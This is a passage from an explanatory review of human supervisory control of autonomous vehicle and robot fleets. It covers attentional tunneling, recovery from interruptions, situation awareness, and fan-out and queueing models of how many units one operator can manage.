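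The operator cannot make this comparison without knowing that vehicle 6 has stopped. A two-second look at the map may be enough to find out, and the operator can then go back to helping vehicle 4. The crew of Flight 401 could have worked on the light for as long as their fuel allowed if one of them had kept checking the altimeter. Tunneling often consists of skipping such checks, and resuming them interrupts the job much less than abandoning it would.

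Checking the map is worthwhile only if it could change what the operator does next. If every other vehicle stops safely and reliably alerts the operator when it has a problem, the operator loses little by not looking.

### Detecting tunneling from eye movements

Control room staff could intervene if they knew that an operator was tunneling. Intensely focused people tend to move their eyes less often, look at each point for longer and scan fewer areas of the display. In *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunneling*, Régis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) developed a method for identifying fixations (the pauses between eye movements) and tested measures based on it with people supervising a robot.

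Other researchers have looked for signs of tunneling in the overall pattern of gaze. In *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019), thirteen people performed simulated piloting tasks at different levels of workload, some of which the researchers expected to cause tunneling. The researchers then used machine learning to relate each person's mental state to the self-affinity of their gaze, which is how closely eye movements over short periods resemble those over longer ones.

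Both approaches address the first part of Wickens's definition better than the second. Long fixations on vehicle 4's cameras show that the operator is concentrating, which may be necessary given the situation on the street. The fleet's software records what the eye tracker can't, including which other vehicles have stopped and for how long. A useful warning would need data from both. For example, it could trigger when the operator has not looked at the map for 40 seconds and a vehicle on it has been waiting for 30. The system would still need some estimate of harm to avoid interrupting an operator who is right to keep watching vehicle 4.

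### Breaking the fixation

An alarm can help, as sound did for the drone pilots, but people absorbed in a problem can miss sounds as well as images. On Flight 401, a chime sounded for half a second and nobody responded.

Frédéric Dehais and colleagues have tried a countermeasure that briefly removes the information the operator is focused on and shows the neglected information in its place. The operator then does not have to decide to look elsewhere.

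Researchers first developed this countermeasure, which interrupts the operator, for pilots, and then tested it in a 2011 experiment on people supervising a ground robot. While a participant was trying to identify a target, the robot's battery ran low and it began to return to base. Participants without the countermeasure tended to keep working on the target and fight the automation. The countermeasure helped participants understand what the robot was doing and let it return. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved a single robot and one staged conflict in which giving up the target was clearly correct. In a fleet, the same interruption would sometimes pull an operator away from the unit that most needed attention.

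Milder methods may be enough. A 2014 experiment compared five ways of notifying air traffic controllers about an aircraft on a large screen. Participants sometimes missed colour changes, but they never missed a notification that used a pulsating box around the aircraft, concentric circles, or dimming of the rest of the screen. The circles and dimming disrupted their main task, but the box did not.

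Removing the display is a stronger form of dimming the screen, so the problems dimming causes are a reason for caution about removal. An operator can safely lose the picture for a second while choosing a path for a stationary vehicle, but not while remotely steering a moving one.

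## Returning to the rest of the fleet after an interruption

By the time vehicle 4 clears the last cone, the operator has spent 70 seconds on one street, which interrupted the job of watching the fleet. Psychologists have studied interruptions mostly with computer tasks that stay frozen until the person comes back, but a fleet keeps moving. The operator has to remember what they were about to do and also find out what has changed.

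### The interruption on a timeline

Suppose the operator saw that vehicle 1 was heading for a depot with a locked gate and decided to phone ahead. Vehicle 4 seemed more urgent, so the operator postponed the call and opened vehicle 4's cameras.

| Clock | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:20 | Operator notices the amber marker | Interruption lag begins |
| 10:00:35 | Operator opens vehicle 4's cameras | Interruption begins |
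| 10:01:45 | Vehicle 4 clears the cones | Interruption ends |
| 10:01:50 | Operator phones the depot | Resumption lag ends, after 5 s |
| 10:02:30 | Operator is up to date on all five vehicles | Recovery ends, after 45 s |

*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) defines the interruption lag as the short period between learning of an interruption and turning to it, such as the time between a phone's first ring and the answer.

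The resumption lag ends with the operator's first action on the interrupted task. This is easy to time when the task consists of clicks, but monitoring consists mostly of looking. One operator may phone the depot after five seconds while still knowing nothing about vehicles 3 and 5. Another may study the map for a minute, understand it fully and have no reason to click on anything. The length of the lag therefore doesn't show whether an operator has caught up.

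### How an unrehearsed goal fades

Many older theories assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a stack and returns to the most recent one without forgetting it. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that people remember goals in the same fallible way as other facts. In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at any moment directs behaviour. Activation depends partly on how often and how recently the person has thought of the goal:

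m = ln(n/√T)

Here m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it. In the model, a person can bring a goal to mind once every tenth of a second, so the example below counts T in tenths of a second. A goal whose activation is below zero is normally too weak to retrieve without help.

Suppose the operator thinks about phoning the depot for two seconds, which makes n = 20, and then gives vehicle 4 their full attention.

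| Time since forming the goal | T | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 20 | 1.50 |
| 10 s | 100 | 0.69 |
| 40 s | 400 | 0.00 |
| 72 s (vehicle 4 is clear) | 720 | −0.29 |

The goal's activation falls to the retrieval threshold after 40 seconds and is below it by the time vehicle 4 is clear. With three seconds of thought instead of two, the goal would have lasted 90 seconds. Thinking about the call again for seven tenths of a second while helping vehicle 4 would also have been just enough to keep its activation above zero. These times are approximate because the equation assumes that the person's thoughts of the goal are spread evenly over its lifetime. Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment, so a weak goal sometimes comes to mind anyway.

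Other goals interfere as well. To help vehicle 4, the operator has to find the end of the trench, check the oncoming car and draw the path, and each of these is a new goal. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. If a new goal arises every seven seconds and each gets two seconds of thought, the interference level is about 1.0 by their formula. The depot call's activation drops below this level after five or six seconds, long before it becomes too weak to retrieve. From then on, the operator is more likely to think of something to do with vehicle 4 than of the depot call.

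Thinking harder about every goal would not solve this, because strongly remembered goals interfere more once they are finished. For goals that arise every seven seconds, Altmann and Trafton estimate that one to two seconds of thought is about right. They took the seven-second pace from people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those people's planning times loosely support the estimate. They spent about 2.4 seconds on each goal, which included using that goal to work out the next one.

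In the model, a cue can bring back a goal that has become less active in memory than competing goals, but only if the person noticed the cue together with the goal before the interruption and notices it again afterwards. Vehicle 1's marker could serve as a cue if the operator looked at it while deciding to phone the depot. The interruption lag is the operator's last chance to link the marker to that goal.

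Without a good cue, the operator might not return to the call at all. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to intentions that people must remember to carry out later, and fits it to data from a classic prospective memory experiment.

### Longer and harder interruptions

In the 2004 experiment, 96 students planned missions for simulated tanks. At unpredictable moments, the computer made them spend 30 to 45 seconds classifying radar contacts as friendly or hostile. After returning to the planning task, they needed an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first action, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions.

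*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested the model's prediction that the delay depends on the length of the interruption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to a task of following a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students took 1.55 seconds to resume after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in sessions without interruptions.

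The second experiment, with another 12 students, used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. The resumption lag rose quickly at first and began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the averages closely:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(interruption in seconds)

This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. Each doubling of the interruption adds only about 0.13 seconds.

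Students also made more mistakes after longer interruptions, resuming with the wrong step 2 percent of the time after 3 seconds away and 10 percent after 38 or 58 seconds. Monk and colleagues left these errors out of the resumption lags, so the lags understate the full effect of a long interruption.

The third experiment varied what 36 students did during the interruption. Those who saw a blank screen took 1.32 seconds to resume, those who followed the aeroplane took 1.61, and those who compared each spoken letter with the one before it took 1.79. Resumption time also rose fastest with interruption length in the letter task, which left the least opportunity to rehearse. Working out how to get a vehicle around a trench is probably more like the letter task than a blank screen. Hodgetts and Jones also found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions.

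Some older experiments found that the length of an interruption made no difference. Monk and colleagues point out that many of these measured performance on the whole task, which can hide a short delay. In their first experiment, students clicked about every 0.5 seconds between interruptions, compared with every 0.95 seconds when they weren't interrupted. People who speed up like this may finish no later than usual. The older experiments also often used interruptions of 30 seconds or more, by which time most of the fading in memory of the task has already happened.

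Besides decay, another possible explanation is that more interference from other goals builds up during a longer interruption. Monk and colleagues prefer decay partly because an earlier experiment found that people resumed faster when interruptions came more often, even though more interruptions leave more old goals to interfere. But those people may have rehearsed more because they expected another interruption soon, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

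For a fleet operator, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. If the curve held slightly beyond the tested range, the resumption lag after a 70-second interruption would be 1.8 seconds. The operator would probably need longer, because catching up on five vehicles is much harder than finding the next button on a video recorder, and the vehicles, unlike the recorder, may have changed during the interruption.

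Responses also stay slow after the first one. In 2007, Altmann and Trafton analysed more than 13,000 interruptions and found that response times fell along a smooth curve over about the first ten responses, or roughly 15 seconds. They suggest that people recover the context of a task piece by piece, with each piece they remember cueing the next. Even if an operator makes the first decision quickly after returning, the decisions that follow may therefore be slower than usual.

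### Preparing to come back

In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested whether a moment of preparation helps people resume a task. Students at Cardiff University planned all their moves, then solved a puzzle by moving five coloured disks among three pegs to match a picture. After the third of six moves, a short questionnaire about their mood sometimes appeared. The researchers timed the fourth move.

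| What happened after the third move | Time to make the fourth move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 3.50 s |
| Questionnaire in a corner, puzzle still visible | 4.91 s |
| Two-second pause, then questionnaire over the whole screen | 4.81 s |
| Questionnaire over the whole screen at once | 6.65 s |

The two-second pause before the interruption helped about as much as keeping the puzzle in view throughout, which suggests that this moment is especially useful. The students apparently used it to prepare without being told to. But the pause saved only 1.84 seconds, so it moved the work earlier without reducing the total. In a fleet, it would also delay help to the stuck vehicle by two seconds. The pause may still be worthwhile if the operator would otherwise forget the depot.

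Altmann and Trafton's own evidence on preparation is weaker. In the 2004 experiment, students had two, four, six or eight seconds' warning of each interruption, during which the tank display was either visible or blank. A visible display clearly helped only with eight seconds' warning. Even that benefit seemed to arise because students with a blank screen resumed more slowly than they did after shorter warnings, while students with a visible display resumed no faster. Boredom could explain why the students with a blank screen slowed down.

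John Anderson and Scott Douglass offered another account in 2001, in which people seldom prepare because they can usually work out a forgotten goal from what is in front of them. Hodgetts and Jones argue against this for their puzzle. Students took 19 or 20 seconds to plan before the first move but much less time to resume, so they seem to have remembered part of the plan. The benefit of the pause is better evidence than this comparison, which is not quite fair because the initial planning covered six moves and only three remained.

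Hodgetts and Jones also changed the puzzle while students were away from it. They swapped the colours of the disks, and of the matching picture, so that the same moves would still solve it. Students took 5.69 seconds to make the next move, compared with 4.83 seconds when the colours stayed the same. In another experiment, changing the colour of the pegs had no effect, so people can apparently ignore a change that is irrelevant to their plan.

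The last experiment combined a three-second pause with the colour change, and the pause helped students only when the disks kept their colours. This is a problem for fleet operators, because their cues would be the markers on the map, which move. An operator who linked the depot call to a marker on the ring road may look there again and find nothing. Cues that stay the same, such as a vehicle's number or the depot itself, should be more dependable.

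### Remembering a fleet that no longer exists

Even an operator who returns from vehicle 4 remembering exactly where the other five vehicles were at 10:00:35 will have an out-of-date picture, because a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers 583 metres in 70 seconds.

Rehearsal helps an operator remember an intended action, such as phoning the depot, but it may worsen their awareness of the fleet's current state. An operator who keeps thinking "vehicle 1 is on the ring road" only strengthens a memory that became false when the vehicle reached the gate.

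Some information about a vehicle goes out of date much faster than the rest. Its load and destination may stay the same for an hour, its street for a minute and its distance from the car in front for a second or two. After an interruption, the operator can safely rely on memory for the load but has to check the street again. Even a person with a perfect memory, who could have resumed the disk puzzle at once, would need to look at the map before resuming supervision of a fleet.

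St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, used the term "situation awareness recovery" for regaining awareness of a changing situation, such as in airspace monitoring or firefighting, after an interruption. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness Recovery*, studied people's eye movements during this recovery. In their first experiment, participants watched short videos of an operator supervising vehicles and then answered questions about the situation, with or without an interruption beforehand. In the second, they guided vehicles to targets themselves. The interruption was a visual search in a different panel of the display.

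People recovering from an interruption surveyed the scene quickly before acting on any one part of it. They looked at more objects, spent less time on each, and were more likely to look again at objects they had already seen. They also had longer resumption lags.

Gartenberg and colleagues use the memory-for-goals model to explain why people scan more after an interruption. People scan to make up for what has faded from memory, and objects they looked at earlier remind them of their plans. This explanation is reasonable, but people would also look again at familiar objects to see whether they had changed. It is hard to tell from eye movements alone whether people are looking more because they forgot or because their information is out of date. An experiment could separate the two by freezing the vehicles during some interruptions and letting them move during others. Any extra scanning in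 the moving condition than in the frozen one would be due to the changes.

The earlier paper *Situation awareness reacquisition in a supervisory control task*, by Gartenberg, McCurry and Trafton, used an interruption that was part of the job. Participants guided several drones around hazards to their destinations. In one condition they also had to complete a short task with a drone's payload when the drone arrived, and the researchers found patterns of eye fixations that marked the return from this task. The payload task is more like helping vehicle 4 than an unrelated visual search is. While helping one unit, the operator can also learn something about the others, for example that vehicle 6 will soon reach the same roadworks.

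### Changes that happen while the operator looks elsewhere

An operator who scans the map may still miss what has changed. If a marker jumps while they are watching, the movement draws their attention. If it jumps while they are looking at one vehicle's cameras, they miss the movement and can detect the change only by comparing the map with their memory of it, which is why change blindness is common after a glance away.

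A flash or a closing window can mask a change in the same way, even if the map stays in view. In a 2004 experiment by Paula Durlach, people watching a military map detected 79 percent of the changes in icons' positions when nothing distracted them, but only 37 percent when a distraction, such as a window closing, coincided with the change.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes the experiment with the jumping map icons. Participants supervised one drone and one ground vehicle, and they missed most of the jumps. Sixteen people aged 18 to 26 took part in the first stage of the experiment, and each mission lasted about five minutes.

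The tasks left participants little time to look at the map. When the drone detected a possible target, they had six seconds to zoom in and identify it. The ground vehicle stopped seven times per mission, either at a place to inspect or at an obstacle such as a log or ditch. Participants then had to open its camera view and tell it whether to continue or find another route. They also listened for their call sign among 20 messages and answered questions about the mission.

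Participants missed the most jumps when the ground vehicle's status bar flashed to announce a stop. They missed fewer when the jumps came while they were working with the drone, with no flash to mask the change. A request for help can therefore hide a change elsewhere while drawing the operator to the stopped vehicle.

In the second stage, software identified the drone's targets for the participants. With this help, they noticed more changes and had a lower workload, especially when the software switched on only after they had been missing changes. This suggests that they missed changes partly because they had too much to do. An operator who is busy after an interruption, because two vehicles need help one after the other, for example, will probably miss more changes than an operator who can study the map without other tasks.

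The experiment doesn't show how many changes an operator of a large fleet would miss, because it had only two vehicles and the icons that jumped represented targets. Operators might watch their own vehicles' markers more closely. But many real changes are less visible than a jump. For example, Vehicle 1's marker stops moving when it reaches the gate, and a stationary marker doesn't attract attention.

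### What should grow with the fleet, and what researchers have measured

A larger fleet should take longer to catch up on, because the operator has more units to check and more of them will have changed since the operator last looked. Suppose each unit does something the operator needs to know about at random times, once every 300 seconds on average, and checking a unit takes two seconds. The table shows the situation after 70 seconds away.

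| Span | Other units | Units the operator is now wrong about, on average | Time to check every other unit once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 s |
| 12 | 11 | 2.3 | 22 s |
| 30 | 29 | 6.0 | 58 s |

Even these figures are optimistic for a large fleet, because they assume the operator was fully up to date before the interruption. When the interruption begins, an operator who has been checking 30 units in turn, at two seconds each, last saw the average unit about 30 seconds earlier. With six units, the gap is about six seconds.

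With 30 units, the operator's information about the first unit is nearly a minute old by the time they have checked the last. With enough units, an operator may never be up to date on all of them at once, even without interruptions. Recovery would then mean returning to the usual level of awareness, and researchers would have to measure that level before they could say how long recovery takes.

Memory for goals may suffer too. If doubling the number of units doubles the rate of new goals, the interference level rises by about 0.35 according to its formula, which is roughly the activation an unrehearsed goal loses when its age doubles. But more frequent interruptions may encourage operators to rehearse, as they seem to have done in the earlier experiment that Monk and colleagues describe.

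All of this is prediction, because none of the experiments in this section compared recovery times for different numbers of units. They measured how recovery changes with the length of the interruption, its difficulty, the chance to prepare, and changes to the display. There appears to be no direct measurement of how recovery time grows with the number of units. Researchers have tracked operators' eyes with four and with eight simulated vehicles, but differences in ordinary scanning don't show how long operators take to catch up after an interruption. The closest result is Squire and Parasuraman's finding that switch costs were no higher with eight robots than with four. But that finding concerns the time to give the next command, and an operator can give a command to one robot without knowing what the other seven are doing.

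A direct test would interrupt operators of, say, 4, 8 and 16 units for the same length of time, then ask them about randomly chosen units at several delays after their return. It would also need to ask the same questions without an interruption, because operators of 16 units probably know less about each one to begin with. Recovery time may grow less with fleet size than the table suggests, because operators can skip units that are unlikely to have changed, and those who rely on requests for help may not rescan the fleet at all.

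## How the delays add up as the fleet grows

While the operator works on vehicle 4, other stopped vehicles may have to wait. How long they wait depends on how often vehicles stop, how long each job takes and how many vehicles share the operator. Researchers have combined these quantities in formulas, queueing models and simulations, which can give very different limits for the same fleet.

### How many interactions fit into one neglect time

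The simplest estimate is fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), derive from the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. If the operator interacts with a robot for IT seconds and can then neglect it for NT seconds, the robot takes IT/(NT + IT) of each cycle. Fan-out is the number of such shares in the operator's whole time:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

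With a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 60, each robot takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 6.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the "plus one" by counting the interactions that fit into the time one robot runs on its own. If the first robot runs for 300 seconds before it needs help again, the operator can complete 60-second interactions with five other robots in that time, which makes six robots in all.

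This schedule keeps the operator busy 100 percent of the time and requires each robot to need help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit under ideal conditions, and a fleet of that size would be a poor choice in practice.

Longer interactions lower the limit. If the 60 seconds covers only solving the problem, and the operator first needs 20 seconds to understand it, the interaction time is 80 seconds and fan-out falls to 300/80 + 1 = 4.75. The operator can then handle four whole units instead of six.

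Fan-out also depends on how far a unit's performance may fall before it counts as needing help. Crandall and colleagues measured this decline with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. After 30 seconds of neglect, expected performance was about 40 percent of capacity for robots that followed a series of waypoints, and zero or close to it for robots under two more hands-on forms of control. A designer can count those 30 seconds as neglect time for the waypoint robots only if 40 percent is acceptable.

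Conditions outside the fleet affect fan-out as much. A delivery vehicle that runs for an hour between 70-second stops has a fan-out of about 52. If heavy rain makes it stop every ten minutes, its fan-out falls below 10, even with the same software and operator.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer, but the robot gets less done. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run for a long time on its own, but writing the instructions may take so long that fan-out falls.

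### Testing the equation with 18 robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This method overestimated neglect time in real use, because operators redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, before it got stuck. They also gave robots shorter trips than necessary because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

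The researchers then switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their new equation divides activity time by interaction time without adding one. For a vehicle that stands still while it gets help, the two equations differ by one vehicle. If activity time is 300 seconds and interaction time is 60 seconds, the new equation gives 5 vehicles and the original gives 6, because the original also counts the vehicle the operator is helping.

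Researchers tested the equation by having eight people race to find ten targets in a maze. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. Fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 for robots that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that could plan a path around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

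All three types had the same controls, so their interaction times should have been equal. Olsen and Wood divided activity time by the number of active robots and got similar results for all three, as the equation predicts.

This is weaker support than it seems. The average number of active robots must equal the rate of commands multiplied by the average time a robot stays active after a command. Dividing that time by the number of active robots therefore gives the average time between commands, whatever the operator was doing in between. The experiment shows that people gave commands at about the same pace to all three types of robot, but it doesn't directly show how long they took to deal with each robot.

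When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, the number of active robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and the time between commands rose by about 39 percent. They suggest that people with more active robots spend longer monitoring them and switching between them. Slower robots may also have given people less reason to hurry. If Olsen and Wood's explanation is right, an interaction time measured with one robot is too short for a fleet, and the fan-out calculated from it is too high.

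### Counting the time units spend waiting

The original formula has no term for a unit that needs help and isn't getting it. Cummings and Mitchell added one in 2008:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Here WT is wait time, the time a unit spends in the queue plus the time its problem goes unnoticed because the operator has lost situation awareness. If the units in the example wait 40 seconds on average before their 80-second interactions, fan-out falls from 4.75 to 300/120 + 1 = 3.5.

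The revised figure reflects how much of the time each unit spends below an acceptable level. A fan-out of 3.5 means that each unit is below that level for 1/3.5 of the time, or 29 percent. A unit that waits 40 seconds doesn't use up 40 seconds of the operator's time, because the operator may be helping another unit or doing nothing. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

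The estimates of the waits come from an experiment with 12 people aged 20 to 42, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participant changed their plans when new threats, targets or failures appeared. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

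The researchers gave three people each of four levels of automated help with the schedule:

| Level | What the operator received |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on how to avoid them |
| Superactive | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing that the operator had 30 seconds to veto |

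The average interaction lasted 81.5 seconds, the average wait in a queue was 35.0 seconds, and the average wait because of lost awareness was 263.7 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the sessions with fewer events and 72 percent in the busier ones. These percentages count interaction time as waiting, since the drone was still in trouble during it. Excluding interaction time would raise the share due to lost awareness.

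Counting the waits lowered the estimated capacity in the busier sessions by 36 percent with superactive help and by up to 67 percent with other levels of help. Automation that does much of the work can therefore still leave a substantial delay, because the operator has to notice when a plan needs changing.

### The group that worked on the wrong problem

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2006), participants with active help did worst in the busier sessions, although they had more advice than those with the manual table or the plain timeline. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to a button for requesting a later deadline at a target. The display highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and participants kept requesting delays to smooth them out. Under pressure, they treated unlikely problems 10 to 15 minutes away as if they were as certain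 as problems in the next 5 minutes.

The advice also solved only one conflict at a time, so following it could create another later. While these participants fixated on the future schedule, they missed drones that needed help now. Long queues then formed late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan came due at once. The revised fan-out formula reflected these problems, unlike the original.

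People coped with overload in different ways. One participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a dangerous area before sending two home. Temporarily supervising fewer drones may be a sensible response to overload, although two people are too few to establish that.

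The experiment had only three people at each level of help, so one unusually slow participant could change a group's result considerably. The wait due to lost awareness had a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds, almost as large as its average, and showed no statistically significant overall difference between the four levels. The effect of having more events was clearer, because every participant experienced both conditions.

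The researchers also had to infer lost awareness from inactivity. They counted it whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was neither helping it nor doing another task. An operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it would count as unaware, which could exaggerate the largest of the three delays.

The simulation also ran about four times faster than a real mission. This shortened the time between a drone's problems but not the time a person needed to understand them. An operator working in real time might therefore manage more drones than these estimates suggest, at least until boredom became a problem.

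### Why waiting grows faster than the fleet

The revised formula takes wait time as an input, but wait time depends on the number of units. A queueing model can calculate it. Suppose one operator looks after N units, notices every problem immediately and helps units in the order they stop. Each unit runs for an average of 300 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes an average of 60 seconds. Both times follow exponential distributions, so short times are common, long ones are rare, and a unit that has run for ten minutes is no more likely to stop in the next second than one that has just started.

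This is a finite-source queue, because a unit that is already waiting cannot stop a second time. If r is the average intervention time divided by the average running time, the chance that the operator is free is

P₀ = 1/[1 + Nr + N(N − 1)r² + … + N!rᴺ]

With four units, r is 0.2 and the sum in brackets is 1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.0384 = 2.5104. The operator is free 39.8 percent of the time and busy the other 60.2 percent.

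At 60 seconds per intervention, an operator who is busy 60.2 percent of the time completes one every 99.7 seconds. With four units taking turns, each gets help about once every 399 seconds. Each unit runs for 300 of those seconds, receives help for 60, and waits in the queue for the remaining 39.

The same calculation for other spans, and for interventions lengthened by 20 seconds of reorientation, gives the following results.

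| Units | Operator busy, 60 s each | Mean queue wait | Units running | Operator busy, 80 s each | Mean queue wait | Units running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10 s | 1.6 | 40% | 17 s | 1.5 |
| 4 | 60% | 39 s | 3.0 | 71% | 68 s | 2.7 |
| 6 | 81% | 85 s | 4.0 | 90% | 153 s | 3.4 |
| 8 | 93% | 156 s | 4.6 | 98% | 275 s | 3.7 |

Doubling the fleet from four units to eight quadruples the wait. When a unit stops in a fleet of four, an average of 0.65 of the other three are already stopped. In a fleet of eight, the average is 2.6 of the other seven. There are slightly more than twice as many other units, and each is more likely to be stopped because it waits in a longer queue.

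Reorientation has a similar multiplying effect. Adding 20 seconds makes each intervention a third longer, but it increases the wait by about three quarters with four units and nearly four fifths with six. The wait would grow almost as much if the operator spent those 20 seconds after the intervention, catching up on the fleet before opening the next unit.

Larger fleets still get more done, but each new unit adds less. With 60-second interventions, going from six units to eight adds an average of only 0.6 running units. The number running can never exceed five, however large the fleet, because the operator can restart only one unit a minute and each then runs for five minutes. Olsen and Wood's version of fan-out also gives five.

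The waits calculated from the queue can also be used to check the revised fan-out formula. With 80-second interventions and three units, the average wait is 39 seconds, close to the 40 assumed earlier, and the formula gives 3.5, so one operator can supervise three units. With four units, the wait rises to 68 seconds and the formula gives 3.0, so four are too many. With 60-second interventions, the largest fleet that passes this check is four units, compared with the original fan-out of 6. A fleet that passes has, on average, no more than one unit in trouble at a time, which is a reasonable standard for delivery vehicles but probably too lax for aircraft.

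### The 70 percent rule

Designers often use a simpler rule: keep the operator busy no more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell report that performance gets significantly worse above this level. They cite a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, a 1983 book on models of human–machine interaction, and a 2007 experiment on supervising missiles. In the example, the rule would allow four units with 60-second interventions and three with 80-second ones.

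Queueing theory explains why utilization needs a limit below 100 percent, but not why that limit should be 70. In the simplest queue, where requests come from an unlimited number of sources, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the length of a job, where ρ is utilization. That is 1 job length at 50 percent, 2.3 at 70, 4 at 80 and 9 at 90, with no sudden change at 70. The 1978 study was a queueing analysis, so its 70 percent limit may come more from this mathematics than from a change in how people perform.

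There is some separate evidence that people respond more slowly when they are busier. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) had 74 people supervise a mixed team of simulated vehicles. Higher utilization was associated with longer waits due to inefficient attention, which are separate from the time a vehicle spends in a queue. This supports the idea behind the rule, but does not by itself identify 70 percent as the right limit.

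Utilization depends on whether monitoring and thinking count as work, so control rooms that use the rule should measure utilization the way the studies behind the rule did. This is difficult when those studies used different tasks.

A more serious problem is that slow noticing can make an operator look less busy. Suppose the operator of six units, with 60-second interventions, takes 40 seconds to notice each problem. Utilization falls from 81 to 76 percent, because units take up none of the operator's time while they sit unnoticed. But each unit is now out of action for 174 seconds per stop instead of 145. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the largest source of delay was, by definition, time when operators were inactive, so a utilization limit could not have revealed it.

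### When units fail together or differ from one another

Fan-out and the queueing model both treat units as independent. Suppose instead that an error in the shared map stops all six vehicles at once and each needs 60 seconds of help. The first gets it immediately and the last waits five minutes, for an average wait of 150 seconds instead of 85. The operator's total daily workload might not change. Correcting the map might free all the vehicles together, but only if the operator realises they share a problem.

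Dependence between units can also help. Crandall and colleagues measured how 13 people guided robots while doing other tasks, and used the results to predict how quickly teams of three robots would find nine targets. They then had 24 other people supervise such teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with nothing nearby. The predictions still ranked the teams in almost the right order, which may be enough for choosing between designs.

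For fleets with different kinds of unit, Crandall and colleagues replace fan-out with a feasibility test. A team passes if each unit's neglect time is at least as long as the combined interaction times of all the other units. Four delivery vehicles, each with the usual neglect time of 300 seconds and interaction time of 60, would fail alongside a drone with a neglect time of 200 seconds and an interaction time of 40. The vehicles need 240 seconds of attention in total, but the drone can be left for only 200.

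The test can be too strict, because it assumes that the operator helps every other unit before returning to the first. Here the operator could help the drone, two vehicles, the drone again and then the other two vehicles. That round takes 320 seconds and leaves no unit alone for too long. However, the operator has to switch between kinds of unit more often, and neither the test nor the schedule includes the added switch costs. The finding that switch costs were the same with four robots as with eight came from robots of one kind, so it is weak evidence about mixed fleets.

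### When interventions take longer in a larger fleet

Assuming exponential intervention times is pessimistic in one respect, because very long jobs cause much of the waiting in a queue and real interventions may vary less in length. In the simplest queue, making every job the same length would halve the average wait at the same utilization.

It is more optimistic to assume that the average stays the same as the fleet grows. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They expect planning to depend very little on the number of robots. But they expect choosing to take longer when there are more robots to compare, and understanding to take longer too. They think the effort of understanding each robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

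Waits grow much faster if each added unit lengthens interventions by even a few seconds. If interventions take 60 seconds with four units and 80 with eight, doubling the fleet raises the average wait from 39 seconds to 275, a sevenfold increase. If interventions still took 60 seconds with eight units, the increase would be fourfold.

Interruptions can lengthen jobs too. Froehle and White (2014) studied a hospital radiology department, where interrupted staff may forget part of what they have learned about a case and have to repeat work. Their simulation included this extra work, which a model with fixed job lengths would leave out. An operator with a larger fleet can be interrupted in this way more often.

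False alarms also take up the operator's time without helping any unit. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that fan-out leaves out false alarms and assumes that the operator moves between robots in an ideal sequence. A designer can include false alarms in the queueing model by making units need attention more often and making some of the interventions very short.

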